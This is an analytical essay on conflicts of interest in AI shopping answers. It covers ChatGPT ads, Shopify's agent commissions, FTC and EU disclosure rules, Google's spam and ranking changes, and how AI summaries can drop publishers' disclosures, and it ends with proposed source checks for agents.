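OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States on February 9, 2026. According to OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, the ads appear below answers for users of the Free plan and the low-cost Go plan, and OpenAI chooses them based on relevance and advertisers' bids, among other things. The program had reached 89 countries by October, and OpenAI reported ad revenue at an annual rate of $1 billion on August 31, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026). Google has shown ads in its AI Overviews on desktop computers since May 2025, as Maier and colleagues note, and had expanded them to eleven more countries by December 2025.

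Fortune (2025) reported that when OpenAI introduced purchases inside ChatGPT in September 2025, it planned to charge merchants what it called a small fee on each sale. In January 2026, PYMNTS's *Shopify Merchants to Pay 4% Fee on ChatGPT Checkout Sales* put the fee for shops that use Shopify at 4%. Forrester's *Manage The Emerging Costs Of Agentic Commerce* adds Shopify's usual payment charge of 2.9% plus 30 cents. On a $100 sale, the shop would pay $7.20, including $4 to OpenAI.

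That fee may no longer apply. OpenAI's mid-2026 help page *Shopping from Shopify merchants in ChatGPT* says that buyers pay on the merchant's own site. PYMNTS reported in January that checkout in Google's AI Mode and Gemini, and in Microsoft's Copilot, would carry no additional fee "for now".

Shopify's merchants can also reach buyers through Claude, according to Retail Brew (2026), and through Perplexity, according to PYMNTS's *Shopify Brings Merchant Catalogs to ChatGPT, Perplexity and Copilot*. An AI company that connects to a shop's catalogue doesn't necessarily earn anything from a sale.

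### Shopify's commission for agents

Shopify has also begun to pay the companies behind shopping agents, which extends the affiliate model to the agents. In *Shopify Now Lets Stores Pay The Company Behind Your AI Shopping Agent*, Manic (2026) reported in October that the commission is 0.3% of orders for promoted products and that stores can add more.

Shopify's *Earn with promoted placements* describes how developers can earn commission when their agents search Shopify's catalogue. Shopify mixes promoted products into the ranked results. If the buyer follows the agent's link and buys something within seven days, the agent's company earns the commission on every eligible item in the order. A shop's extra commission applies only if the buyer pays in Shop, Shopify's own marketplace. The program is still an invitation-only preview. Under Shopify's rules, participants must label promoted products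 and disclose the commission where the law requires it.

At the base rate, a $100 pair of running shoes would earn the agent's company only 30 cents. In Shopify's example, the total commission on a pair of shoes is 1.5%, or $1.50 at the same price. In July, Shopify still paid a flat rate and told developers that "you don't need to evaluate or compare per-product rates". The flat rate avoided the bias that unequal commissions create on affiliate sites, until shops could add their own commissions.

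The search results that Shopify sends to the agent contain the commission rate for each promoted product. Unless the developer removes that field, the model may read the rate together with the product's name. The flight experiments suggest that many models would respond only weakly to the rate. But the developer writes the model's instructions and could tell it to prefer products with higher rates.

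### What OpenAI promises

OpenAI says that ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers, that they run on separate systems from the chat model, and that ChatGPT can't see the ads next to its answers unless the user shares one with it. If so, ChatGPT differs from the models in the flight study, whose instructions named the sponsors. The study shows what could happen if an operator named sponsors in a model's instructions, but it isn't evidence that OpenAI does this.

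OpenAI makes a similar promise in *Shopping with ChatGPT Search*, which says product results are "not ads, nor influenced by any OpenAI partnerships". The journalist John Battelle (2026) is sceptical about how long such promises will last. In *First Look at OpenAI Ads*, he points out that OpenAI reserved the right to add new ad formats and "buying models", and he expects the simple ads of February to become a much more sophisticated business.

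Outsiders could test part of the promise by checking whether ChatGPT recommends brands more often after they start advertising, compared with similar brands that don't advertise. As with tests of vendors' lists, they would need to collect many repeated answers and account for other marketing that began at the same time as the ads.

Even if OpenAI keeps all these promises, they cover only its own conflict of interest. For example, ChatGPT didn't need a payment from Shopify to cite Shopify's own rankings. OpenAI also says that its shopping research feature avoids "low-quality or spammy sites", but that description doesn't fit a well-written list on a large company's blog.

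### Why a paid operator has less reason to filter

Suppose 1,000 teams ask an agent about help desk software. If the agent reads Cedar's list, 70 teams buy Cedar, and if the operator filters the list out, 40 do. Each buyer pays $1,800 for the first year, and the operator earns a 1.5% commission, or $27 per sale.

> cost of filtering = (70 − 40) × $27 = $810

An operator that earns no commission loses no income by removing Cedar's list. It may still leave the list in, because recognising such pages takes work and the list may contain prices and features that the agent can't easily find elsewhere.

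The $810 is the most the operator could lose by excluding Cedar's list. If the other 30 teams bought Alder at the same price, and Alder's maker paid the same commission, the operator would lose nothing. Its incentive to keep the list depends on whether it earns more from Cedar than from the products buyers would choose instead. Advertising has a less direct effect, since an operator can sell the space below an answer whichever pages the answer cites. But an operator might hesitate to exclude the pages of a company that buys a lot of ads.

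Wu and colleagues point out that a platform also depends on its users having a good experience, so bad recommendations could eventually cost it more than it earns from sponsors. This deterrent is strongest when buyers can tell that the advice was bad. A customer who pays twice as much for a flight may see the cheaper fare later, but a team that chooses Cedar may never learn that Alder would have suited it better.

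## What the law requires publishers to disclose, and what AI summaries leave out

The law seldom stops a company with a conflict of interest from giving product advice, but it often requires the company to disclose the conflict. Most of these rules depend on the buyer seeing the page. An AI agent can give the buyer a ranking from a page that complies with every rule but omit the disclosure.

### The American rule and the guides

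In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces section 5 of the FTC Act, a general ban on unfair and deceptive business practices. Two more specific texts matter for comparison pages.

A binding FTC rule on reviews took full effect in October 2024. Under 16 CFR 465.6, a business may not "materially misrepresent, expressly or by implication" that a site it controls provides independent reviews of a category that includes its own products. A court can impose a penalty of up to $53,088 per violation, according to the FTC's *Warning Letter* (2025), a staff template for companies suspected of breaking the rule. To obtain a penalty, the FTC must prove that the business knew, or can fairly be taken to have known, that the practice was deceptive and prohibited.

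In its *Trade Regulation Rule on the Use of Consumer Reviews and Testimonials* (2024), the FTC explains that "independent" refers only to claims that the reviews don't come from a business that sells any of the products reviewed. An affiliate site that earns commissions but sells nothing itself therefore falls outside this section of the rule.

The FTC also narrowed the section before adopting it, after commenters warned that the draft could cover retailers that sell house brands and media companies whose critics review films by an affiliated studio. The final version applies only to material misrepresentations and excludes consumer reviews. Summaries can get that exclusion wrong. *FTC Consumer Review Rule Enforcement* (2026), a note by the law firm KJK, describes the banned sites as ones that pose as independent consumer forums, but the section covers sites that publish the verdicts of supposed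 experts or testers, which is how most comparison pages present themselves.

The other text is the FTC's *Guides Concerning Use of Endorsements and Testimonials in Advertising* (2023), usually called the Endorsement Guides. They are the agency's interpretation of section 5 and not binding law, so the FTC still has to show in each case that a practice was deceptive. An endorsement is an advertising message that consumers are likely to take for the opinion of someone other than the advertiser. Under the Guides, an endorser's connection to the seller must be disclosed if it could affect how much people trust the endorsement and the audience wouldn't reasonably expect it. This applies even if only a significant minority of the audience doesn't know about the connection.

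Both texts require online disclosures to be unavoidable. The rule adds that a disclosure fails if the reader has to click a link or hover over an icon to see it.

### Three pages under these rules

Suppose Cedar's maker publishes its list of help desk tools on Cedar's own blog. Most human readers can see from the logo at the top who published it. If nothing on the page suggests that the list is independent, the page probably doesn't violate section 465.6. The maker's praise of Cedar probably isn't an endorsement either, because readers can see whose opinion it is. So US law usually lets a vendor rank itself first, even though the ranking provides almost no evidence of quality.

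A disclosure may not be enough, depending on the page's wording. If Cedar's maker called the list an independent comparison, that would be a false express claim, which the FTC believes a contradictory disclosure can't cure. If the page only implies independence, such as by discussing Cedar in the third person like any other product, whether it is deceptive depends on the net impression of the whole page, including any disclosure.

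In the warning letter, FTC staff say any website that claims to rate or rank a type of product must clearly disclose if a seller controls it. The rule itself is less strict. It forbids misrepresentation but doesn't require a notice on every page. The difference could matter for many vendors, since Minuttia and Convex Works found a clear disclosure on only 16% of self-promotional lists. It matters less if a logo and a familiar web address count as disclosure.

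Suppose Cedar's maker secretly owns a separate site called Help Desk Reviews and publishes the same list there. Section 465.6 was written for this situation. The FTC gives almost the same example in the Endorsement Guides, in which a trampoline maker runs a review site under the name of an independent institute. That example is based on a real case from 2017, when the FTC took action against trampoline sellers who ran review sites with supposedly unbiased ratings and certifications. The case predates the rule, so the sellers didn't face the civil penalties that such conduct can bring now.

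Disclosing that it owns a review site lowers a company's legal risk but doesn't necessarily eliminate it. Commenters asked the FTC to exempt sites that disclose the relationship, but the FTC chose the net-impression test, which considers the overall impression a site gives consumers. Nectar's ownership notice on SleepAuthority was enough to defeat Casper's false advertising claim, but Casper sued as a competitor under a different law, and the case was decided before the FTC's rule existed.

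The third page is a list on an affiliate site, with a notice about commissions in the footer. The FTC (2025) gives the example of a blogger who independently reviews coffee makers and earns a share of sales made through links. The reviews should clearly disclose the payment, because readers might give them less weight if they knew about it. A notice in a footer below a dozen product entries probably isn't clear enough, because readers could easily miss it. The FTC also rejects a disclosure that an influencer puts only on a profile page.

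Even a prominent notice only has to make the nature of the connection clear, so a site can state that it earns commissions without giving the rates. But a notice may not be enough if the site ranks a product first because its seller pays more. In another FTC example, a headphone site takes money for higher rankings. The agency considers this deceptive even if the site discloses the payments, because the payments determine the order. It also calls a ranking method misleading if sellers rank higher because of their relationship with the site.

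### Sold rankings at LendEDU

The FTC applied this reasoning to LendEDU, a site that compared student loans and other financial products. LendEDU called its rankings objective and unbiased. But according to the FTC's *LendEDU; Analysis To Aid Public Comment* (2020), it gave companies better star ratings and higher positions in return for payment, and also added or removed companies based on payment. According to a law firm's summary on Mondaq, LendEDU also allegedly made companies pay more to keep or improve their places.

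The FTC alleged that 90% of the 126 reviews of LendEDU on the review platform Trustpilot came from employees, their families, friends or other associates, and that all of these gave five stars. LendEDU agreed to pay $350,000 to settle, so no court ruled on the allegations. The FTC approved the final order by a vote of 4-0-1.

Fine print in the site's footer disclosed that advertisers might compensate it, and a page that few people were likely to visit listed the companies. The FTC considered these disclosures far too little to outweigh the site's claims of objectivity. The rankings carried a much plainer notice by the time the agency announced the case. WCBI's *Student loan review site sold rankings to lenders, FTC claims* quotes it: "This compensation impacts where products appear in the table below." The 2020 order required LendEDU to disclose how payments influenced its content. Under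 the 2023 headphone example, even the plainer notice would be inadequate for a ranking that companies had bought.

The case also includes an early version of the problem with AI summaries. According to the complaint, as quoted on Mondaq, a Google search for the best student loan refinancing companies produced a "featured snippet", an extract from a web page shown above the ordinary results, with LendEDU's eight picks. Searchers could read the picks without opening the site and seeing its footer.

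### A guide that claimed to have no ties

The Lanham Act lets competitors, but not misled buyers, sue over false advertising. In the Ninth Circuit case *Ariix, LLC v. NutriSearch Corporation* (2021), a supplement company sued the publisher of a guide that rates nutritional supplements. Ariix alleged that its competitor Usana paid NutriSearch and the guide's author, Lyle MacWilliam, hundreds of thousands of dollars a year in speaking and promotion fees in exchange for the top rating. Usana's payments allegedly made up more than 90% of MacWilliam's income. Yet the guide stated that neither he nor NutriSearch was associated with any manufacturer in it.

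A lower court had dismissed the case, and the appeals court revived it. The judges treated the guide's star ratings as opinions, because someone has to choose the criteria, even scientific ones. They compared the ratings to college rankings. But the guide's claim that it had no association with any manufacturer was factual, so Ariix could try to prove it false. Casper's suit against Hales had depended on a similar distinction between opinions about comfort and assurances about manufacturers' influence.

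The court called its decision narrow. It assumed that Ariix's allegations were true, as courts do at that stage, and wrote that merely failing to disclose a bias or financial interest wouldn't necessarily make a review commercial speech. The Lanham Act applies only to commercial speech, which has weaker constitutional protection than other speech, so a reviewer who doesn't disclose being paid is safer from this kind of lawsuit than one who denies being paid.

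The law also covers only statements meant to sell the defendant's own goods, and NutriSearch was allegedly promoting Usana's. *Agency liability theory satisfies "commercial advertising or promotion" requirement* (Tushnet, 2023) reports that the lower court let the case continue in April 2023 because NutriSearch had plausibly acted as Usana's agent. The court also cited a 2016 case in which a website allegedly earned commissions on sales of a product that competed with the plaintiff's, which gave the site a financial stake in promoting that product. That reasoning could help a vendor sue an affiliate site, but the site must also have made a false statement of fact, and ranking Cedar above Alder isn't one.

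### Europe and the United Kingdom

The European Union's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive lists practices that are always unfair. These include showing search results without clearly disclosing paid advertisements or payments for a higher ranking, paying for editorial content that promotes a company's own product without making the payment clear in the content, and falsely giving the impression of not acting as a business. A company also misleads consumers if it hides the commercial purpose of a practice, the context doesn't reveal that purpose, and the omission is likely to affect a consumer's decision.

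Cedar's secret review site would probably break these rules. Whether the affiliate list does would depend on how visible its notice is. The ban on undisclosed paid rankings applies to results that answer a consumer's search, so the ban on hidden paid content better fits a fixed article with a purchased first place. An AI agent that answers a shopping question with a ranked list looks much more like a search service, so an operator who took money for a higher position would arguably have to disclose it. But if the agent repeated Cedar's list without payment, the ban on paid rankings wouldn't apply.

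The directive protects only consumers, meaning people who buy for purposes outside their work. It doesn't protect a company choosing help desk software, although self-promotional lists are most common in business software. A separate EU directive prohibits misleading advertising to businesses but has no comparable list of banned practices. Section 465.6 of the American rule contains no consumer-only limit.

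The UK's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 replaced the British version of the consumer rules in April 2025. It keeps the ban on undisclosed paid editorial content and adds bans on fake reviews and on reviews that conceal an incentive. It also lets the Competition and Markets Authority rule that a company has broken consumer law and fine it up to 10% of its worldwide turnover, without going to court. The FTC, by contrast, needs a court to impose penalties under its review rule.

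### Enforcement since 2025

In a warning letter dated December 22, 2025, FTC staff told a company they had reason to believe it was violating or had violated the review rule, and asked for a plan to comply within five business days. The letter isn't a formal finding, but further reports could lead to a lawsuit.

Company-controlled review sites are on the letter's list of prohibited practices, but the sample accusation in the template is against a company that paid employees to get five-star reviews from friends and family. Fake customer reviews are easier to prove than an implied claim of independence on a vendor's blog, so they are probably the more attractive target for enforcement. Neither the letter nor the attached rule mentions AI answers.

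### How a summary loses the disclosure

A person who opens Cedar's list sees the logo, the menu with its link to Cedar's prices, and perhaps a sentence saying that Cedar is "our product". An agent might turn all this into "Cedar is the best choice for small teams", followed by a small link. One can argue that this misleads the user even if the page misled nobody:

1. The user would give the recommendation less weight if they knew who published the page and what the publisher gains.
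2. The agent had this information.
3. The answer omitted it.
4. Therefore the answer misled the user, although the page disclosed the conflict.

The first premise is plausible for verdicts, because a vendor ranking its own product first is much weaker evidence than an independent tester doing so. A buyer who mistook Cedar's ranking for a tester's would be far too confident in it. The premise is less plausible for plain facts such as a price.

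It is less certain that people would discount the verdict. Voters discounted predictable newspaper endorsements, but in Salvi and colleagues' experiment, a "Sponsored" label and a warning made no significant difference to how often people chose the books a chatbot promoted. The chatbot was actively pitching those books, which may have offset the label, but the result still suggests that some users would follow the recommendation despite the disclosure.

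The second premise holds for only some pages. Cedar's blog has the company's name in its address, so an agent that recommends Cedar can work out the connection. An affiliate notice is easier to lose, because the agent's tools may drop it before the model reads the page. The model then can't take the commission into account when it chooses a product. This could change the recommendation, since most of the models Wang tested were less likely to choose a product labeled "Sponsored". If Cedar's maker hides its ownership of Help Desk Reviews, the page has no disclosure to lose, and it misleads both the agent and the user.

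The third premise has counterexamples. Ray reports that Google's AI Overviews, when asked for the "real best SEO experts", warned that the industry was "saturated with self-proclaimed experts". Claude often adds a similar warning when asked this question. These warnings are useful, but they cover the whole field and don't identify which cited pages are by people recommending themselves. Search marketing experts are also an unusually well-known case of self-promotion. Nobody seems to have published a count of how often AI answers disclose a source's interest when they recommend ordinary products.

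### Is the link enough?

An AI company could reply that its answer discloses the source by linking to the page. A user who wants to know who published the ranking can click the link and see the logo and the notice.

Few people click the links in an AI summary. The rate was 1% in the Pew Research Center study that Ray cites. At that rate, if 1,000 people read a summary that recommends Cedar, about ten would follow any of its links, and not all of those would choose the one to Cedar's blog. The study covered Google searches of all kinds, and a buyer about to spend $1,800 a year probably checks sources more often than someone looking up a fact. But even if buyers clicked ten times as often, at least 90% wouldn't see the blog page.

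The figure also doesn't cover people who check AI answers in other ways. Most AI users in L.E.K. Consulting's survey said they verified the answers, and a search could lead them to the notice on the original page.

In one of its examples for advertisers, the FTC considers a disclosure inadequate because it appears only after a click on "more", while the influencer's endorsement is visible at once. An AI answer has the same layout when its recommendation is in the text and the publisher's interest is behind a link. But the FTC's standard applies to people who already have a duty to disclose, and it isn't clear that an AI company has one if it has no stake in the product it recommends.

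A link can sometimes reveal a conflict of interest even if the user doesn't click it. If the answer recommends Cedar and the link's visible label reads "Cedar company blog", an attentive user can see the conflict. The label is less helpful if it shows only the article's title, and it doesn't help at all if the source is an affiliate site.

Even if all three premises hold, the conclusion follows only if the user took the recommendation for neutral advice. Someone who assumes that AI answers mostly repeat marketing isn't misled when one does. The omission also does little harm if three independent testers support the same recommendation. The argument is strongest when the answer depends on a single page with a conflict of interest, the agent has read the notice, and the wording suggests that the agent compared the products itself.

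### Who might be liable

A publisher whose page lacks a proper disclosure can be liable whether or not an AI agent reads the page. A vendor that paid for the placement can be liable too. The FTC says that advertising agencies and similar intermediaries may be liable if they hire and direct endorsers who don't make the necessary disclosures. This could include GEO firms that buy places in other people's lists.

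A publisher's duty is less clear when its page has a clear notice but the AI agent omits it. The publisher doesn't write the AI's answer, but the review rule requires a disclosure to meet the standard in every medium through which people receive it. Similarly, the Endorsement Guides treat a notice that is clear on a computer but not on a phone as inadequate, because some people will see the advertisement on a phone. A regulator could extend this reasoning to a vendor that writes a list mainly for AI agents and knows they usually omit the notice. That would be a new use of the rule, and a publisher could reasonably object that it can't control another company's software. The publisher could at least disclose its interest in the same sentence as its verdict, as in "we make Cedar, and we rank it first", which would make the two harder to separate in a summary.

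The AI company's position is the least settled. In the closest example in the Endorsement Guides, an eye clinic reposts a tennis player's praise. If the player's disclosure doesn't appear clearly in the repost, the clinic should add one. But the clinic is advertising its own business. An AI company that repeats Cedar's ranking without being paid isn't obviously advertising anything, so its answer may not count as an endorsement. The general ban on deceptive practices could still apply, particularly if the company promoted its recommendations as unbiased, as LendEDU did.

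An AI company sued in the United States might also invoke section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which protects online services from liability for content that others provide. Whether this covers an answer the company's own model writes is disputed. The protection fits a direct quotation from Cedar's blog better than a new sentence that presents Cedar's claim as the agent's own advice.

The law is clearer when the operator earns money from the sale. An agent that recommends Cedar and collects a commission resembles the coffee blogger with affiliate links, and its operator would probably have to disclose the commission in the answer itself. That duty wouldn't require the operator to tell the buyer that the ranking came from Cedar's blog.

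## Filters, ranking rules and their costs

The law may not require an AI agent to reveal that a ranking came from Cedar's blog, so buyers depend largely on what search engines and AI companies do about such pages. A search engine can rank them lower, and an agent can give their verdicts less weight. Google appears to have ranked some vendors' sites lower in 2026, though perhaps not because of their lists.

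### The falls of January 2026

Around January 20, 2026, dozens of websites began to lose visitors from Google's ordinary search results, although Google hadn't announced an update. Ray examined more than 40 of them and found that most had published large numbers of self-promotional lists. An earlier article by Ray describes seven software companies' sites in detail. The declines are measured with a visibility index, which estimates how prominently a site appears in Google's results.

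| Fall in visibility | Pages in the site's blog or guides | Self-promotional lists | Lists as a share of pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49% | About 30,000 | 191 | 0.6% |
| 43% | 2,780 | 228 | 8.2% |
| 42% | 1,980 | 76 | 3.8% |
| 38% | 2,790 | 267 | 9.6% |
| 34% | 7,700 | 340 | 4.4% |
| Not given | 1,420 | 61 | 4.3% |
| 29% | 1,700 | 10 | 0.6% |

Across the six sites with a known fall, the correlation between the percentage of pages that were lists and the percentage fall is 0.06, practically zero. Lists made up 0.6% of the pages both at the site that fell most and at the one that fell least. One might expect a clear positive correlation if the lists caused the falls, but six sites are too few to rule out an effect, especially since Ray chose only sites that had fallen.

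The sites shared other habits that Google might penalise. Many had expanded quickly. Ray ran several of their articles through a detection tool, which classified all of them as AI-generated. Ray also found new dates on articles that had barely changed, misused rating labels, and templates repeated across hundreds or thousands of pages. A few other sites fell heavily without publishing many self-promotional lists, and Ray acknowledges that the lists may be only part of the explanation.

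Grow and Convert, the agency that writes product lists for vendors, argues that Google is penalising bad writing rather than self-promotion. As evidence, it shows six client pages whose rankings didn't drop in late January. But the agency picked the six itself, and it avoids ranking products or calling a client the best, so its pages differ from the ones Ray counted. It also misreports Ray's figure for one site as a fall of 85%, when the site fell 43%. The 85% is the share of the site's visibility that came from its guides.

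Growth Memo made a broader comparison of Google's results for the same 2,400 queries in January and August. Lists of all kinds held 19% to 20% of the first places in January and 15% to 16% in August. Growth Memo describes this as almost 4% fewer lists, but the drop is about four percentage points, or roughly a fifth of the January share.

Vendors' lists don't seem to account for that decline. Of the vendor-written lists in the study, 62% gained estimated traffic after January, and the median page gained 38%. However, Growth Memo describes these as gains among lists that were performing well in August. If the study included only those lists, it left out any that Google had already pushed out of the results, which would make vendors look more successful than they were.

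PPC Land points out that the two sets of findings are compatible if Google's January change affected a narrow group of sites and did not penalize the format itself. In August, 46.2% of the result pages for business software still had a vendor's list in the top ten, so an agent researching help desk software could have found one easily. Google started another broad ranking update in November, so these figures may be out of date.

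### What the spam policy forbids

On May 15, 2026, Google extended its definition of spam to include "attempting to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search". Schwartz shows in *Google confirms spam policies apply to AI Overviews and AI Mode* that the previous definition mentioned only attempts to rank content highly. Sites that break the policy may rank lower in the results or disappear from them.

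Google's spam policy doesn't mention lists in which a company ranks its own product. Cedar's list would count as spam only if Google considered it deceptive or manipulative, and Cedar's maker could argue that it is ordinary marketing.

The more specific rule on "scaled content abuse" forbids producing many pages mainly to manipulate rankings rather than to help users. In its guide to AI search, Google applies this rule to separate pages for every variation of a query, including the queries that a model derives from the user's question. A vendor with 300 nearly identical lists is therefore at much greater risk than Cedar's maker, which has one. But an agent can repeat a biased ranking after reading only one list.

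Google's link spam rules cover some deals between companies. They forbid excessive link swaps, and they forbid paying for posts with links unless the links carry a tag that stops them from improving the other site's ranking. The examples don't include a paid article that names Cedar without linking to it, even though an AI answer can repeat the name without any link. In its guide, Google says only that seeking inauthentic mentions "isn't as helpful as it might seem". The new wording on AI responses could cover such articles, but it doesn't make this clear to companies buying placements.

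Many companies apparently accept that risk. Ray (2026) reports in *Prediction* that several firms openly sell places in lists to influence AI answers, usually without mentioning labels or disclosure. Google is also enforcing its policies more often, with four spam updates in 2026 by early October, compared with one in all of 2025.

Google's staff are more direct than the policy. *John Mueller Says Eventually Systems Will Catch The AI Spam* (Schwartz, 2026) reports that when an interviewer asked Google's John Mueller about using listicles to do well in AI search, he answered that Google's systems would eventually catch up. *Google Told CMOs To Stop 'Top 10' Listicles. Here's Its Example* (Southern, 2026) reports that in November Google's marketing account told marketing chiefs to stop publishing "top 10" listicles.

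### Affiliate pages and borrowed reputations

Google's rule against "thin affiliation" covers affiliate pages that copy product descriptions and reviews from the seller without adding anything. Google says good affiliate sites add, for example, original reviews, rigorous testing and product comparisons. A site with original text that ranks products by commission wouldn't be thin under this definition, although other rules might apply.

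Google's site reputation policy covers outside content that a site publishes mainly because the site already ranks well. One example is a medical site with a low-quality "best casinos" page written by an outside company. The policy could also affect a magazine that lets an outside company fill its review section with little editorial control. It doesn't apply to a list that Cedar's maker writes for its own blog, and Google accepts affiliate links in articles as long as the publisher treats the links appropriately.

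Since August 30, 2026, the consequences have depended on where the searcher is. For searchers outside the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway), a Google reviewer can impose a penalty that directly affects the offending section's place in the results. The penalty has no effect for searchers inside the area, but Google may instead treat the section as separate from the main site, so that over time it ranks on its own merits.

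Google's *Update to the Site Reputation Policy* (2026) says the change followed discussions with the European Commission. It also warns that if the Digital Markets Act, the EU's law on large online platforms, is applied too broadly, it could prevent Google from dealing with real threats to its search results.

A buyer in New York might therefore no longer see a "best" list that a buyer in Paris still finds. Google's AI answers draw on its search rankings, so the two buyers could also get AI answers based on different sources. A section that Google ranks separately from the rest of its site would gradually lose some of the benefit of the site's famous name, but Google says this separation isn't automatic.

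### From rankings to AI answers

Google published a new explanation of how its AI features choose links in November 2026. *Google Explains How Links Are Selected & Shown In AI Overviews* (Schwartz, 2026) reports that the model first writes an answer from the search results, and the system then links to pages that support it. Google calls this linking step corroboration.

A page can support a statement without being independent of it. If the answer says that Cedar is the best choice for small teams, Cedar's own blog fully supports that claim. The links may show the site's name and icon, so an attentive buyer might notice the connection, but none of the steps Schwartz quotes involves checking whether the page's owner is also the company behind the recommended product.

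Google's AI answers now also support "Preferred Sources", and "Highly Cited" labels highlight original reporting in more places, according to Android Central's *Google is giving a big credibility upgrade to AI overviews in Search*. These labels may help readers find good journalism, but they don't show whether a site earns a commission.

Ray's newer figures suggest that Google's AI answers have become less favorable to vendors that praise themselves. Rijo (2026) reports in *Google AI Overviews cut self-ranking listicle citations 38%, Lily Ray finds* that in October 2026, Google left the publisher out of the recommendation in 83% of the answers that cited its self-promotional page. The June figure was 69%, but that was a share of the cited lists rather than of the answers, so the two may not be comparable. Citations of these pages also fell 38%, though that could be a side effect of lower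 search rankings. Even so, both results are unfavorable to these vendors, and a change aimed at self-promotion is more plausible now than it was in June.

### Other AI companies

When Google demotes a page, this can also affect other companies' agents that use Google's search results. Ray thinks ChatGPT is probably one of these agents, but also considers it less able than Google to detect manipulation. Seer Interactive reported a drop in ChatGPT's citations of listicles, but this was mostly because ChatGPT gave fewer citations overall, so it is weak evidence that ChatGPT filters listicles out.

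OpenAI says its shopping research aims to avoid low-quality sites, but this aim doesn't address whether a site is independent. Anthropic's search tool lets developers allow or block particular sites. A company can therefore control what its own agent reads, but someone has to decide which sites to list.

Claude's warning about self-proclaimed search marketing experts is the only such warning Ray describes outside Google. In the tests described earlier, Perplexity and Microsoft's Copilot cited self-promotional pages despite any filter they may have had against them.

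### Checks an agent could make

An agent's developer can address biased pages without waiting for a search engine to remove them. The software that fetches pages could attach a note about the publisher's interest to each one before the model reads it. A specific note would probably work better than a general instruction to be careful, as the "Sponsored" label did in Wang's test.

The easiest check is to compare the page's owner with the products the page ranks. If the web address contains the name of a recommended product, the publisher almost certainly has a stake. Companies with several brands require more work. For example, vpnMentor and ExpressVPN have the same owner under different names. The software could look for the owner on the "about" page or in a list of known corporate groups.

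For affiliate sites, the software should look for commission links. Google allows paid links if they carry a "sponsored" or "nofollow" tag. These tags are in the page's code, so the software needs to check for them before an agent receives only the text. It should treat "nofollow" as a weaker sign than "sponsored", because sites also use it on unpaid links. If a company pays a publisher a fixed fee for a place in its list, the page may show no trace of the payment.

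An agent should judge each claim on a page separately. It can use a vendor's site for the vendor's own prices, user limits and features, but shouldn't treat the vendor's ranking of itself first as a recommendation. Praise for a competitor can count as some evidence, unless the two companies have agreed to promote each other. If a vendor's blog gives a competitor's price, the agent should try to confirm it on the competitor's site.

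Before recommending a product, the agent should look for at least one source that neither sells any of the products nor earns money from their sale. Five pages that copied one review count as one source. If no independent source exists, the agent can still list the options, but it should say that it found no independent comparison.

The answer should include the publisher's stake next to the claim it affects. "Cedar's maker ranks Cedar first" is only two words longer than "Cedar ranks first", and it lets the buyer discount the ranking.

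### One query, five pages

Suppose a buyer asks an agent for the best help desk software for a team of ten, and the agent finds five pages. The pages and products in this example are invented.

| Page | Main claim | What the checks find | What the agent uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar's blog | Cedar first, Alder second | Cedar's maker owns the page | Cedar's price, and the praise of Alder |
| Help Desk Reviews | Cedar first | Cedar's maker owns the site, if the ownership check succeeds | Nothing from the ranking |
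| An affiliate site | Birch first | Commission links to Birch | Features to confirm on Birch's site |
| Alder's pricing page | $15 per person a month | Alder's maker owns the page | The price |
| A small tester | Alder first | No stake found | The ranking |

An agent that counted first places would choose Cedar, which has two of the four. After the checks, the evidence favours Alder. Using the earlier illustrative rates for testers and for vendors that praise a rival, the chance that Alder is the best of ten products rises from 10% to about 83%.

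If the ownership check for Help Desk Reviews fails, the agent will mistake the site for a second independent tester and estimate only about 68% for Alder. Alder still wins, but two secretly owned sites could be enough to put Cedar ahead.

The agent's answer might read:

> Alder looks like the best choice for a team of ten. An independent tester ranks it first, and Alder's website lists a price of $15 per person a month. Cedar's maker also recommends Alder, though it ranks Cedar first. Birch ranks first on a site that earns commission on Birch sales.

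Google's answer for "best help desk software" recommended Zendesk, Freshdesk and Help Scout, and cited Pylon's list under Help Scout. The checks might not change those three picks, since Pylon and Crisp both recommend them against their own interest. But the buyer would learn that Pylon sells a product that competes with Help Scout, and the agent would look for a source that doesn't.

### What filtering costs

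Blocking vendors' websites entirely would be simpler than judging each claim, but it would remove the best source for many facts. In Indig's benchmark, the agent relied mostly on vendors' own pages for such facts. Vendors can also know things that independent reviewers don't cover. For example, the agency Grow and Convert says its article on trucking software explains the needs of bulk haulers in a discussion that doesn't exist elsewhere online. The agency has an interest in saying so, but the claim is plausible for such a narrow subject.

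Filters also remove pages that are not self-promotional. Suppose an agent reads 1,000 pages, 110 of them self-promotional comparisons, and its filter correctly flags 90% of these but also wrongly flags 5% of the other 890. It would remove 99 self-promotional pages and about 45 others, so nearly a third of the removals would be mistakes. Labelling a page does less harm than removing it when the filter is wrong, because the model can still read the page.

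A strict requirement for independent sources would probably hurt small vendors the most. If only four of ten help desk tools have independent reviews, and each of the ten is equally likely to suit the buyer best, an agent that recommends only reviewed products will miss the best one at least 60% of the time. A product may lack reviews because it is poor, but it may also be new. To keep the rule from mainly protecting famous brands, an agent could list unreviewed products in a separate group and explain why it is uncertain about them.

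Search rankings may already favour better-known sources. Growth Memo found that publishers supplied 46.8% of the highest-ranking lists and brands or vendors only 19.2%. A shift from vendors to publishers doesn't necessarily reduce the conflict of interest, since many publishers earn commissions.

Hiding source names reduced models' preference for some sites over others in experiments by Song and colleagues, but it also hides the fact that Cedar's blog belongs to Cedar's maker. One possible solution is for software with access to the names to determine who profits, then give the model that writes the ranking the label "the publisher sells the first product" instead of the site's name. Developers would have to test whether the model gives that label the right weight. A detailed page might still reveal its publisher.

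A filter that penalizes only visible conflicts of interest gives vendors a reason to hide them. An ownership check easily catches Cedar's blog because the blog is open about its owner. If the blog's list stops influencing recommendations, Cedar's maker has more reason to buy places on other sites or to set up Help Desk Reviews under another name.

Companies can also use forums to get around the filter. Growth Memo's analysis found Reddit or YouTube on 92% of the Google result pages that had a list in the top ten, and Ray reports that Google's AI answers to "best" queries increasingly cite Reddit. A post by a real customer can be excellent evidence, particularly about problems that appear after months of use. But an employee of Cedar's maker can write a similar post under an invented name, with no company logo or commission link to check.

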